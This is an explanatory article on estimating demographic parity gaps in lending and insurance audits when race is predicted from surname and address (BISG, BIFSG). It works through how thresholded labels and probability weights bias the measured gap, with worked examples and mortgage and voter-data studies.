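# Measuring demographic parity gaps when the protected attribute is predicted

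## Demographic parity gaps and predicted group membership

Demographic parity is a standard for judging decisions such as loan approvals, job offers and university admissions. A decision process meets it when every group, for instance every racial group, receives the favourable decision at the same rate. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups' rates. Computing it requires each person's decision and group, but auditors often have only the decision. They then predict each person's group, usually from a name and address, and compute the gap from the predictions. The result can be well above or well below the true gap, and a more accurate predictor does not always bring it closer.

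### The gap and the ratio

Let Y stand for the decision, with Y = 1 if it is favourable and Y = 0 if it is not, and let A stand for the group, with a for the advantaged group and b for the disadvantaged one. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, define the gap as

δ = P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b),

the share of group a that receives the favourable decision minus the share of group b that does. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from a and 45% of those from b, δ is 15 percentage points. A positive δ means that b fares worse. Where there are more than two groups, the auditor compares them pair by pair.

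An auditor who knows the protected attribute A can estimate the true gap by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The same subtraction using predicted membership gives the measured gap. The measured gap can differ from the true gap by chance, because the sample is small, or through statistical bias, an error that remains however large the sample grows. Statistical bias does not imply prejudice, and even a fair lender's measured gap can be biased.

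US employment regulators have used the ratio of the two rates instead, P(Y = 1 | A = b) / P(Y = 1 | A = a). Guidelines from 1978, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), keeps among its regulations, contain the "four-fifths rule", under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender above has a ratio of 45/60, or 0.75, which would fall below the threshold if the rule applied to loans. The threshold is a rule of thumb. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers.

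The gap and the ratio can rank the same lenders differently. Approval rates of 95% and 80% are also 15 points apart, but their ratio is 0.84, which passes. Rates of 6% and 4.5% are only 1.5 points apart, but their ratio is 0.75, which fails. The ratio also depends on whether it compares approvals or refusals, whereas the gap only changes sign. With approval rates of 95% and 80%, group b's refusal rate is four times group a's.

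The legal basis for such comparisons in the United States weakened in 2026. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. A proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has dropped disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported the change in April, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes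 Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives July 21 as its effective date. Two organisations sued over the change on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the consumer law group that represents them. These legal changes don't affect how the gaps are calculated, or how difficult they are to calculate without knowing who belongs to which group.

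The demographic parity gap δ compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, regardless of qualification, so a lender who applied the same income rule to all applicants would show a gap if the groups' incomes differed. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, contrast δ with measures that compare equally qualified people, such as the difference in approval rates among applicants who would have repaid.

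### Why group membership is missing

CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars US creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, for which lenders generally must collect race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor them. Covered lenders must also collect these facts about the owners of some small businesses that apply for credit. The same bank may therefore know the race of its mortgage applicants but not of its credit card or car loan applicants. This is why researchers often test prediction methods on mortgages, where they can compare the measured gap with the true one.

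A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. However, voluntary answers can be unrepresentative. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that LinkedIn has self-reported race for about 6% of its US members. Those who answer differ from those who do not, so results for the 6% do not carry over to the rest. The LinkedIn team considered reweighting the survey to correct for this but decided that the corrected figures would not be reliable enough to act on.

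Kallus and colleagues write that health plans and hospitals lack race and ethnicity data for most of their members and patients because the data are expensive to collect and people fear that disclosing their race will invite discrimination. Tax authorities often lack these data too. For example, the US individual income tax return has no question about race.

### Two datasets

Auditors usually have two datasets, which Kallus and colleagues call primary and auxiliary. The primary dataset comes from the lender, health plan or platform. It contains the decisions Y and proxy variables Z, such as surname and address, that might predict group membership. The auxiliary dataset, often a census, contains Z and the group A but no decisions. In an example from Kallus and colleagues, the lender's file has an approved applicant called Jones in ZIP code 94122. In the auxiliary data, people with that surname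 and ZIP code are 47% White and 31% Asian or Pacific Islander, with the rest in other groups.

The auditor can't simply join the two files, because they share no identifier such as a social security number. The first file shows how often people with given proxies get approved, and the second shows how people with those proxies divide among the groups. Neither file shows how approval varies with group, which is what the auditor wants to know.

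The pairing also assumes that both datasets describe the same population. Kallus and colleagues point out that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that people with the same proxy values have the same group proportions in both datasets. For example, loan applicants may live in different places from the general public, as long as applicants named Jones in ZIP code 94122 have the same racial make-up as people named Jones in that ZIP code in the auxiliary data.

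### From surname and address to a probability

A proxy model turns Z into a predicted group or, more usefully, into a probability of belonging to each group. The standard one in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the RAND Corporation developed for work on health care. The CFPB later used it in the analysis behind a $98 million car-loan settlement with Ally Bank. Appel, Borden and colleagues describe the data it uses in *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*. One census table gives the racial make-up of each surname shared by at least 100 people, and another gives the racial make-up of each small area. BISG combines an estimate based on the person's surname with one based on their address.

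The combining is where an assumption comes in, because the two tables are separate and neither shows surname and place together. Write s for a surname, g for a place of residence and u for a group. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(u | s, g) = P(u, s, g) / P(s, g),

and the numerator splits into three factors:

P(u, s, g) = P(s) × P(u | s) × P(g | u, s).

The surname table supplies P(u | s). No table supplies the last factor, which describes how people of one race and one surname spread across the country. BISG puts P(g | u) in its place, on the assumption that surname and place are independent given race: among people of the same race, a surname carries no information about where its bearers live. (Koreans named Kim in Los Angeles's Koreatown are one of the exceptions.) The denominator P(s, g) is the sum of the same product over all groups, so P(s) cancels, leaving

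P(u | s, g) = P(u | s) × P(g | u) / Σ [P(v | s) × P(g | v)],

where the sum runs over every group v.

P(g | u), the share of all members of group u who live in place g, is easily confused with P(u | g), the share of the place's residents who belong to u. A neighbourhood table more naturally gives P(u | g), which Bayes' rule converts: P(g | u) = P(u | g) × P(g) / P(u). P(g) is the same for every group, so it also cancels, and in practice one divides each neighbourhood share by the corresponding national share before multiplying.

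In a country where group b makes up 20% of the population and group a the other 80%, an applicant has a surname whose bearers are 40% b and 60% a, and lives in a neighbourhood that is half b and half a. Dividing each group's share of the neighbourhood by its share of the population gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for b and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a. Multiplying these by the surname shares gives 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 for b and 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375 for a. The probability that the applicant belongs to b is therefore 1/(1 + 0.375), or about 0.73.

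The combined probability is higher than the probability from the surname alone (0.40) or the neighbourhood alone (0.50). Both figures are well above the national 20%, so each is evidence for b, and under the independence assumption they reinforce each other. Members of b are four times as likely as members of a to live in this neighbourhood (0.50/0.20 = 2.5 against 0.50/0.80 = 0.625), which raises the odds of b from 2:3, based on the surname alone, to 8:3. An auditor who forgot to divide by the national shares would get 0.40, the same as from the surname alone.

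In practice there are six categories rather than two, and either the surname or the address can dominate the prediction. In mock estimates from Badrinarayanan and colleagues, a person with the surname Johnson in ZIP code 00603, which is in Puerto Rico, has a 0.89 probability of being Hispanic, almost entirely because of the address. A person with the surname Dung in Santa Monica, California, has a 0.90 probability of being Asian or Pacific Islander because of the surname.

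A later variant, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), adds the first name f, which puts one more factor, P(f | u), in the numerator and in each term of the sum. It also requires a broader independence assumption, that given race, the first name carries no information about surname or place. The Census Bureau publishes no table of first names by race, so the original version took one from mortgage applications. Ioan Voicu, who proposed the method, tested it on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. Appel and colleagues note that he found it slightly more accurate than BISG, with the largest improvement for Black applicants, the group for whom BISG does worst.

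### Calibration and accuracy

Such probabilities can be good in two different senses. A proxy model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives probability p of belonging to a group, a share p do belong to it. It is accurate if the label derived from its probabilities, usually the most probable group, is right for most people.

Suppose 100 applicants each have a predicted probability of 0.73 of belonging to b, and the model is calibrated. About 73 of them belong to b, so an auditor who labels all 100 as b gets about 27 wrong. These errors occur because surname and address do not separate the applicants any further. A model that gave the same applicants a probability of 0.95 would be badly calibrated, but it would lead to the same labels and the same errors. If 20% of the country belongs to b, a model that gave everyone a probability of 0.20 would be perfectly calibrated. The auditor would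 then label everyone as not b, which would be right for 80% of people but would miss every member of b.

Neither property guarantees a good estimate of the gap. Appel and colleagues report a remark by Cory McCartan, co-author of a later method in the BISG family, that success in predicting individuals' race is neither necessary nor sufficient for measuring racial disparities well. One auditor can mislabel more people than another and still come closer to the true gap. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on whether the 27 applicants from a in the example get loans as often as the 73 from b, and an auditor cannot learn this from the proxy model.

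### A label or a weight

Chen and colleagues assume that the proxy model's probabilities match the true group shares. Even then, the auditor has to choose how to use the probabilities, and that choice can change the measured gap a great deal.

One option is to convert each person's probabilities into a label. The auditor picks a cut-off q of at least one half, assigns each person to the group whose probability exceeds q, and leaves out anyone who has no probability above q. The thresholded estimator is the difference in approval rates between the labelled groups. The applicant with probability 0.73 counts as a full member of b at a cut-off of 0.5 but drops out of the audit at 0.8. Raising the cut-off makes each remaining label more likely to be right but excludes more people.

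The alternative is to keep the probability as a weight. Each person counts in every group in proportion to the probability of belonging to it, and the weighted estimator is the difference between the groups' weighted approval rates. The same applicant adds 0.73 of a person to b and 0.27 to a. If the lender approves the loan, the applicant also adds 0.73 of an approval to b and 0.27 to a.

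## Treating predicted labels as if they were true

The thresholded estimator treats each predicted label as the person's actual group. Some labels are wrong, so each labelled group includes some members of the other group. Whether this makes the measured gap too small or too large depends mainly on whether the mislabelled people get loans more or less often than the rest of their group.

### Errors unrelated to the decision

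The algebra is simplest under non-differential error, meaning that within each true group, labelling errors are unrelated to the decision. Members of b whom the auditor mistakes for a then get loans as often as those the auditor labels correctly, and the same holds for a.

Let Â stand for the predicted label, and let μ(a) and μ(b) stand for the true approval rates, so that δ = μ(a) − μ(b). The people labelled a are a mixture of true members of a, who get loans at the rate μ(a), and members of b, who get them at the rate μ(b). Their combined rate is

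P(Y = 1 | Â = a) = μ(a) × P(A = a | Â = a) + μ(b) × P(A = b | Â = a) = μ(a) − δ × P(A = b | Â = a).

By the same reasoning, the rate for the people labelled b is

P(Y = 1 | Â = b) = μ(b) + δ × P(A = a | Â = b).

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = δ × (1 − P(A = b | Â = a) − P(A = a | Â = b)).

Wrong labels lower the rate for a and raise the rate for b, so the two rates move towards each other. If the labels are better than chance, the two shares of wrong labels add up to less than 1, and the measured gap has the right sign but is too small. If the labels are unrelated to group membership, the shares add up to 1 and the measured gap is zero, however large the true gap is. More data doesn't help, because the shares stay the same as the sample grows.

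Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to group b and the other 900 to group a, and that the proxy model correctly labels 80% of b and 95% of a. It mislabels 20 members of b as a and 45 members of a as b, so its accuracy is 93.5%. But 45 of the 125 people labelled b, or 36%, belong to a, and 20 of the 875 people labelled a, or 2.3%, belong to b. The measured gap is therefore smaller than the true gap by 36% plus 2.3%, or about 38%.

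If the lender approves 60% of group a and 42% of group b, the true gap is 18 percentage points and the ratio of the rates is 0.70, well below the four-fifths threshold. Using the predicted labels, the auditor measures rates of 59.6% and 48.5%, a gap of 11.1 points and a ratio of 0.81, so the lender passes the four-fifths test despite violating it.

Nearly all of the shrinkage in the measured gap comes from the 45 members of a who are labelled b. They are only 5% of their own group but more than a third of the people labelled b. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the gap shrinks. If the two groups were the same size and the model made errors at the same rates, accuracy would fall to 87.5%, yet the gap would shrink by only 23%. The measured gap for the same lending policy would then be 13.8 points instead of 11.1. An auditor comparing two branches of one bank could mistake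 this for a difference in how they treat applicants, even if the branches differed only in the mix of groups among their applicants.

The formula uses the share of people labelled b who belong to a. Reports on proxy models often give the share of people in b who were labelled b, which can be very different. In *Fair Lending*, a study prepared for a trade association of consumer lenders, Baines and Courchane (2014) applied BISG to about 292,000 mortgage applications whose applicants had reported their race. At a cut-off of 50%, BISG labelled 48.2% of the Black applicants as Black, and 43.6% of the people it labelled Black were not Black. If all of these mislabelled people had been white, and the errors non-differential, the wrong "Black" labels alone would have removed 43.6% of a Black–white gap. Raising the cut-off to 80% reduced the share of wrong "Black" labels to 22.4%, but only 24.2%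 of Black applicants were then labelled Black.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, derive the same quantity, δ times the sum of the two shares, as an upper limit on the error when errors are non-differential. They advise practitioners to trust a gap computed from predicted labels only if the proxy model performs well and the true gap is small, but note that people usually run an audit because they already suspect a gap that is not small. A small true gap makes the error smaller in percentage points, but the measured gap still falls short by the same proportion, and a ratio test such as the four-fifths rule can still go wrong.

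An auditor who knew both shares could undo the shrinkage with a single division, but only if the errors were non-differential. That assumption is plausible for mistakes such as a clerk's slips, but less plausible for errors that come from using surnames and addresses to predict the attribute.

### Two neighbourhoods

People of different races tend to live in different neighbourhoods, which also differ in income, and income affects who gets a loan. When the auditor mistakes a member of group b for a member of group a, that person typically lives mostly among members of group a, often in a richer neighbourhood, and so has a better chance of approval than most of group b.

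Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter with a small invented population of 200 loan applicants in two neighbourhoods.

| Neighbourhood | Applicants from a | Approval rate for a | Applicants from b | Approval rate for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 70% | 30 | 80% |
| Low income | 30 | 20% | 70 | 30% |

The lender approves 49 + 6 = 55 of the 100 applicants from group a and 24 + 21 = 45 of the 100 from group b, so the true gap is 10 points. Within each neighbourhood, b's approval rate is 10 points higher than a's. Group a still has the higher rate overall because most of its members live where approval rates are high.

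Now suppose that the auditor knows only where each applicant lives. Everyone in the high-income neighbourhood has a 0.7 probability of belonging to a, and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood has a 0.7 probability of belonging to b. At a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor labels the whole high-income neighbourhood a and the whole low-income neighbourhood b. The measured rates are therefore those of the two neighbourhoods, 73% and 27%, and the measured gap is 46 points.

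The proxy model in this example is perfectly calibrated, and 70% of the labels are right. If the errors were non-differential, meaning unrelated to the decision, having 30% of each label wrong would have shrunk the gap from 10 points to 4. But the errors are related to the decision, and the measured gap is more than four times the true gap. The lender approves 80% of the members of b who get the wrong label and 30% of those who get the right one. The auditor cannot fix this by moving the cut-off, because any cut-off from 0.5 up to 0.7 gives the same labels, and from 0.7 upwards nobody gets a label.

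In another example from the same paper, the people live in the same places, but the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody with a low one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. The auditor measures 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points, and would report that the lender rejects every member of b, even though it treats neighbours from different groups identically.

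### Differences within and between neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that splits the bias of the thresholded estimator into its sources. It holds for any proxy variables, though it is easiest to follow with neighbourhoods. Take one group, u. The measured rate for u is an average over everyone labelled u, and the true rate is an average over everyone who belongs to u. Both averages include the members of u who have the right label. The measured rate also includes outsiders who have the label by mistake. The true rate also includes members who lack the label, either because the auditor gave them the wrong one or because they dropped out of the audit. The difference between the two averages is therefore, in a large sample,

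measured rate of u − true rate of u = Δ₁(u) × P(A ≠ u | Â = u) − Δ₂(u) × P(Â ≠ u | A = u).

Δ₁(u) is the approval rate of non-members of u minus that of members, among people labelled u. Δ₂(u) is the approval rate of people without the label u minus that of people with it, among members of u. (Chen and colleagues use three weights where this version has two, but the terms add up to the same total for two groups.) The bias in the gap is the bias in the rate for a minus the bias in the rate for b.

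When the auditor predicts race from address alone, Δ₁ compares people of different groups who live in the same kind of neighbourhood, and Δ₂ compares people of the same group who live in different kinds. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the two sources as variation within locations and variation between them.

In the two-neighbourhood example, Δ₁(a) is 80 − 70 = 10 points, Δ₂(a) is 20 − 70 = −50 points, and both shares are 0.3. The measured rate for a is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 18 points too high, at 73% instead of 55%. By symmetry, the rate for b is 18 points too low. Of the 36 points of bias in the gap, 6 come from differences within neighbourhoods and 30 from differences between them. For the lender who looks only at income, Δ₁ is zero and all 60 points of bias come from differences between neighbourhoods.

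The shrinkage formula is a special case of the theorem. Under non-differential error, members of each group get loans at the same rate whether or not they are labelled correctly, so Δ₂ is zero for both groups. Members of b who are labelled a have b's approval rate, so Δ₁(a) = −δ, and likewise Δ₁(b) = δ. Substituting these values into the theorem gives a bias of −δ times the sum of the two shares of wrong labels, as before.

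If b is approved at least as often as a within each neighbourhood, and both groups are approved more often in neighbourhoods where a predominates, no term in the theorem lowers the measured gap, so it cannot be too small. That combination is unusual in real lending. More often, the lender approves a larger share of a than of b in the same neighbourhood, which lowers the measured gap, while differences between neighbourhoods raise it. Whether the measured gap is too large or too small then depends on which effect is larger.

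The cut-off affects this by changing the weights on Δ₁ and Δ₂. Raising it usually leaves fewer outsiders under each label, which lowers the weight on Δ₁, and more members without a label, which raises the weight on Δ₂. A high cut-off therefore tends to push the estimate towards overstating the gap. An auditor who raises the cut-off to get more reliable labels may get a worse estimate, because the members of b who still have a label are those in the most segregated neighbourhoods, which are often the poorest.

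Chen and colleagues simulated both effects with 12,000 people in three neighbourhoods, where group a made up 20%, 50% and 80% of the residents. A cut-off of 0.75 excludes the mixed neighbourhood, because neither group makes up 75% of its residents. The overstatement shrank when they raised group a's incomes relative to group b's within each neighbourhood. It grew when they instead made approval depend more strongly on income, with no racial difference in income within neighbourhoods.

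### Tests on mortgage applications

Mortgage data show which effect is larger in practice. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US applications from 2011 and 2012. Because the public records omit surnames, the researchers predicted race from the census tract alone, using the racial make-up of the tract's adult population in the 2010 census as each applicant's probabilities. They then assigned race using probability cut-offs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and compared the resulting approval rates with the rates by reported race.

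The thresholded estimator got the approval rate of white applicants about right and put the rates of Black and Hispanic applicants too low, so it overstated both groups' gaps with white applicants. The overstatement grew with the cut-off, and so did the share of applicants without a label, from 6.5% at 0.5 to 63% at 0.9. (Using the probabilities as weights on the same data understated the gaps.)

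The theorem accounts for the pattern. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group exceeded the cut-off had lower approval rates than those elsewhere, which raised the measured gap. Within tracts, white applicants generally had higher approval rates than their Black and Hispanic neighbours, which lowered the measured gap. The two effects came closest to cancelling out at a cut-off of 0.5. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a reason to prefer 0.5, since the two errors may not offset each other in other data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the estimator erred in either direction. These applicants live in more mixed neighbourhoods, and their economic position is closer to that of white applicants, so differences between neighbourhoods matter less.

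A tract alone is a cruder proxy than BISG, but Chen and colleagues argue that the overstatements others found with BISG have largely the same cause, because BISG also relies on location. The error rates in Baines and Courchane's study support this argument. At a cut-off of 80%, BISG missed 98% of the Black applicants who lived in tracts less than 10% Black. It also missed Black and Hispanic applicants more often as their incomes and credit scores rose. The Black applicants whom BISG labeled as Black were therefore poorer, on average, than all Black applicants, so a gap computed from them would tend to be too large.

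Baines and Courchane also measured how far BISG distorted a gap, though in interest rates rather than approvals. By reported race, Black borrowers paid 14.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than white borrowers, before any adjustment for credit score or other factors. With BISG, the difference was 26.4 basis points, 87% larger. For Hispanic borrowers, it rose from 19.0 to 29.7. Asian borrowers paid 5.2 basis points less than white borrowers, and BISG enlarged that difference to 7.3. Baines and Courchane obtained the BISG figures by regressing the interest rate on the BISG probabilities, without converting these into labels. The figures are therefore evidence, often cited, that BISG overstates disparities, but they don't show how using labels would affect the gap.

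Zhang (2018), then at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, tested labels in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, comparing several proxies with reported race in mortgage data. When an analysis needs labels, Zhang recommends assigning each borrower to the most probable group under BISG, however low that probability, and reports that this estimates price gaps more accurately than the practices then in use. The rule leaves nobody out, which by the theorem removes one cause of overstatement, but some bias remains. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) count Zhang's study, along with Baines and Courchane's, among those in which BISG tended to overstate the gaps.

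Predicted labels can also understate the gap. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) used 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. Based on reported race, the approval rate of Black applicants was 86.9% of the white rate. BISG labels put the ratio closer to parity, whether assigned with a 0.5 cut-off or by choosing the most probable group, mainly because they made the Black approval rate too high.

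The way Fisher and colleagues built their data may partly explain this result. The public records have no surnames, so they gave each applicant a random surname drawn from the distribution for that applicant's race. Among people of the same race, an invented surname cannot be related to the loan decision, so the errors it causes are non-differential, and such errors tend to shrink a gap. Real surnames may be related to the decision even among people of the same race. Black applicants also made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 6.1% of the area's population. As in the example with 1,000 applicants, when a group is that small, misclassified people from other groups can easily make up much of the predicted group. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* reports a similar result with real names in small-business lending, where BISG errors made racial gaps in approval look 43% smaller,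 though that study used the probabilities as weights.

### Several groups and regression audits

With more than two groups, even non-differential errors can enlarge a gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group a, 50% of group b and 20% of group c. If everyone labelled a belongs to a, but a fifth of the people labelled b belong to c, the measured rate for b is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44%. The measured gap between a and b is then 16 points instead of 10. The effect depends on which groups the model mislabels as which, and with six racial categories there are many possible combinations.

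Xin and colleagues work this out for regression audits, in which the analyst regresses an outcome such as a price on race, often together with other factors such as age. They consider an analyst who enters the predicted label as if it were the true race. Write β with a subscript k for the true effect of belonging to group k. In a regression on race alone, and if errors are unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome, the coefficient that the analyst should expect for label j is

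Σ P(A = k | Â = j) × βₖ,

where the sum runs over every group k. Each coefficient is an average of the true effects of all the groups whose members have that label, weighted by how many of them there are. For two groups, subtracting one coefficient from the other gives the shrinkage formula again.

To see how well this describes real errors, Xin and colleagues used BIFSG to assign the most probable group to each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They matched the voters with car insurance quotes from a price-comparison website. The quotes were for a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, and varied only with ZIP code, age and gender.

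By reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. The people labelled Black were 74% Black and 22% white, while those labelled white were 86% white and 11% Black. For each label, we can average the five racial groups' true differences from white voters, each weighted by the group's share of that label. This gives $2.08 for the label "Black" and $0.37 for the label "white". If the errors had been unrelated to premiums within each race, the measured difference would have been $1.71, about a third too small.

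Using the predicted labels, Xin and colleagues measured a difference of $3.42, which is 29% too large. Mixing the groups took about $0.94 off the true difference, and the relation between the errors and the premiums added $1.71. In the same audit, the same labels understated the differences between Hispanic and white voters ($3.32 instead of $3.55) and between Asian and white voters ($1.77 instead of $2.04).

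The premiums in this test are an extreme case because the quotes depend only on ZIP code, age and gender. Two neighbours of the same age and gender get the same quote, whatever their race. This is close to the example of the lender who looks only at income, because nearly all the racial difference lies between neighbourhoods, where a proxy based on address exaggerates it most. Actual premiums also depend on driving record and, in many places, credit history, so the errors might partly offset each other.

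Predicted labels still overstated the Black–white difference after Xin and colleagues added neighbourhood characteristics to the regression. With controls for age group, gender, and each ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate, the difference was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by predicted label, an overstatement of about 31%. Across ZIP codes, the number of errors varied with racial make-up, and the variation in errors that racial make-up did not explain was still correlated with the variation in premiums that race did not explain.

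Xin and colleagues also prove that wrong labels cannot increase the overall spread of predicted outcomes between groups if the errors only mix the groups and two conditions hold. The number of people given each label must equal the true size of that group, and for every pair of groups, as many people must be mislabelled in one direction as in the other. They describe the errors between Black and white voters in North Carolina as comparatively balanced, but the balance is rough at best, since the model labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black. The result concerns the spread across all groups together, so wrong labels could still widen the gap between two of them.

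The model has been described as relatively accurate for Black voters, based on the finding that 74% of the people it labelled Black are Black. But it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black.

### Ranking models by their measured gaps

Under non-differential error, an auditor could still use measured gaps to choose the fairer of two models, even if the size of each gap is unreliable. The factor by which the gap shrinks depends only on the labels and the groups, so it is identical for every model tested on the same people with the same labels. The model with the larger true gap therefore also has the larger measured gap.

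Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, and measured the gap between Black and other defendants. With reported race, the gaps exceeded 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With race predicted from last names, they were about 0.02, which an auditor could easily mistake for near-equality. The predicted labels also made the random forests look fairer than the decision trees, although the decision trees had smaller gaps when measured with reported race.

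Shrinkage alone could not have reversed the order, so either the label errors must have been related to the predictions of at least one kind of model, or both gaps must have been close to zero and their order due to chance. Either would mislead someone choosing which model to deploy. In a fuller test on the same dataset, Zhu and colleagues measured the gaps of seven models with labels from three name-based classifiers, which were right for 69% of people on average. The true gaps were about 20 points, and the measured ones were off by between 41% and 51% of that, depending on the model. Two models whose true gaps differ by less than this spread can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

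## Using predicted probabilities as weights

Chen and colleagues proposed the weighted estimator as an alternative to labelling. It counts each applicant in every group, in proportion to the predicted probability that the applicant belongs to that group. Its statistical bias has only one source, so the direction of the bias is easier to predict, but the bias can still be large.

### What the weights miss

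The weighted estimate of the approval rate for group u is

Σ P(A = u | Zᵢ) × Yᵢ / Σ P(A = u | Zᵢ),

where both sums run over all applicants i. The denominator is the expected number of applicants who belong to u, and the numerator is the number of approvals that the method credits to u.

Suppose that the probabilities are calibrated (miscalibrated ones add an error of their own) and that the sample is large. Dividing by the number of applicants turns the denominator into P(A = u), the true share of u. The numerator becomes the average of P(A = u | Z) × P(Y = 1 | Z), because people with the same proxy variables all have the same weight, and only their overall approval rate matters. For the true rate, the numerator should be the average of P(A = u, Y = 1 | Z), the share of people with those proxies who both belong to u and get a loan. A joint share minus the product of the two separate shares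 is a covariance, so

weighted rate of u − true rate of u = −E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u).

Here 1(A = u) equals 1 for members of u and 0 for everyone else, and E is the average over all applicants. If members of u get loans more often than other people with the same surname and address, the covariance is positive and the weighted rate for u is too low.

With two groups, the formula for the gap is simpler still. Write p(Z) for the probability of belonging to a, and d(Z) for a's approval rate minus b's among people who share the proxies Z. The covariance for a is p(Z) × (1 − p(Z)) × d(Z), and the covariance for b is the same with the opposite sign. Subtracting one group's bias from the other's gives

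weighted gap = δ − E[p(Z) × (1 − p(Z)) × d(Z)] / (P(A = a) × P(A = b)).

The weighted estimator in effect gives each person the average approval rate of everyone with the same proxies. It therefore measures the gap that would exist if the lender approved members of a and b with the same surname and address equally often, and it misses any difference in their actual approval rates. The factor p(Z) × (1 − p(Z)) is largest at a probability of one half, so a given difference in approval rates between neighbours from a and b biases the estimate most in evenly mixed neighbourhoods and not at all where everyone belongs to the same group.

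### Four lenders in two neighbourhoods

In the two-neighbourhood example, the lender approves 73% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 27% in the low-income one. Group a has 70% of its weight in the high-income neighbourhood, so its weighted rate is 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2%. The weighted rate for group b is 0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 27 = 40.8%. The weighted gap is 18.4 points, much closer to the true gap of 10 than the thresholded estimator's 46, but still almost twice as large as it should be.

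In each neighbourhood, a's approval rate is 10 points below b's, and p(Z) × (1 − p(Z)) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each group makes up half of the applicants, so the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By the formula, the weighted gap is therefore 0.21 × 10 / 0.25 = 8.4 points too large.

Now suppose the lender favours a over b within each neighbourhood instead, approving 80% of a and 60% of b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 40% of a and 20% of b in the low-income one. The true rates are 68% and 32%, a gap of 36 points. The neighbourhood rates are 74% and 26%, which give a weighted gap of 19.2 points. The covariance between membership of a and approval within each neighbourhood is now positive, and the weighted estimate is 16.8 points too small.

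The table adds two extreme lenders, one who looks only at income and one who approves everyone in group a and nobody in group b. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Lender | High-income approval rates (a, b) | Low-income approval rates (a, b) | True gap | Thresholded gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours b among neighbours | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Looks only at income | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
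| Favours a among neighbours | 80%, 60% | 40%, 20% | 36 | 48 | 19.2 |
| Looks only at group | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100 | 40 | 16 |

The lender who excludes b altogether has the smallest weighted gap of the four. Its approvals differ between neighbourhoods only because their mixes of a and b differ, and the weighted estimator splits each neighbourhood's approvals between the two groups. For this lender, even the thresholded estimator is closer to the true gap.

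The lender that favours b among neighbours and the lender that favours a have almost the same weighted gap, though one has a true gap of 10 points and the other 36. The auditor sees approval rates of 73% and 27% for one lender and 74% and 26% for the other. No calculation from such similar figures could reveal how different the true gaps are, so the auditor has to know or assume something about how the lender treats neighbours from different groups.

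### When the weighted estimator is exact

The weighted gap equals the true gap, apart from chance, if the decision is unrelated to group among people with the same proxy variables, a condition called independence given the proxies. (Strictly, the differences only need to cancel out on average, but an auditor would rarely have grounds to expect that.) The condition doesn't require equal treatment overall. The lender who looks only at income has a true gap of 40 points, and the weighted estimator recovers it exactly because neighbours from a and b get the same decision.

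Independence given the proxies holds if the lender computes the decision only from variables in Z, because everyone with the same Z then gets the same decision regardless of group. Chen and colleagues point out that this can happen when a machine learning model makes the decision, since the auditor may know exactly which variables the model uses. In one test, they predicted mortgage applicants' race from income alone, sorted into ten bands, and simulated approvals whose probability depended only on the income band. The weighted estimator was unbiased, even though income predicts race poorly.

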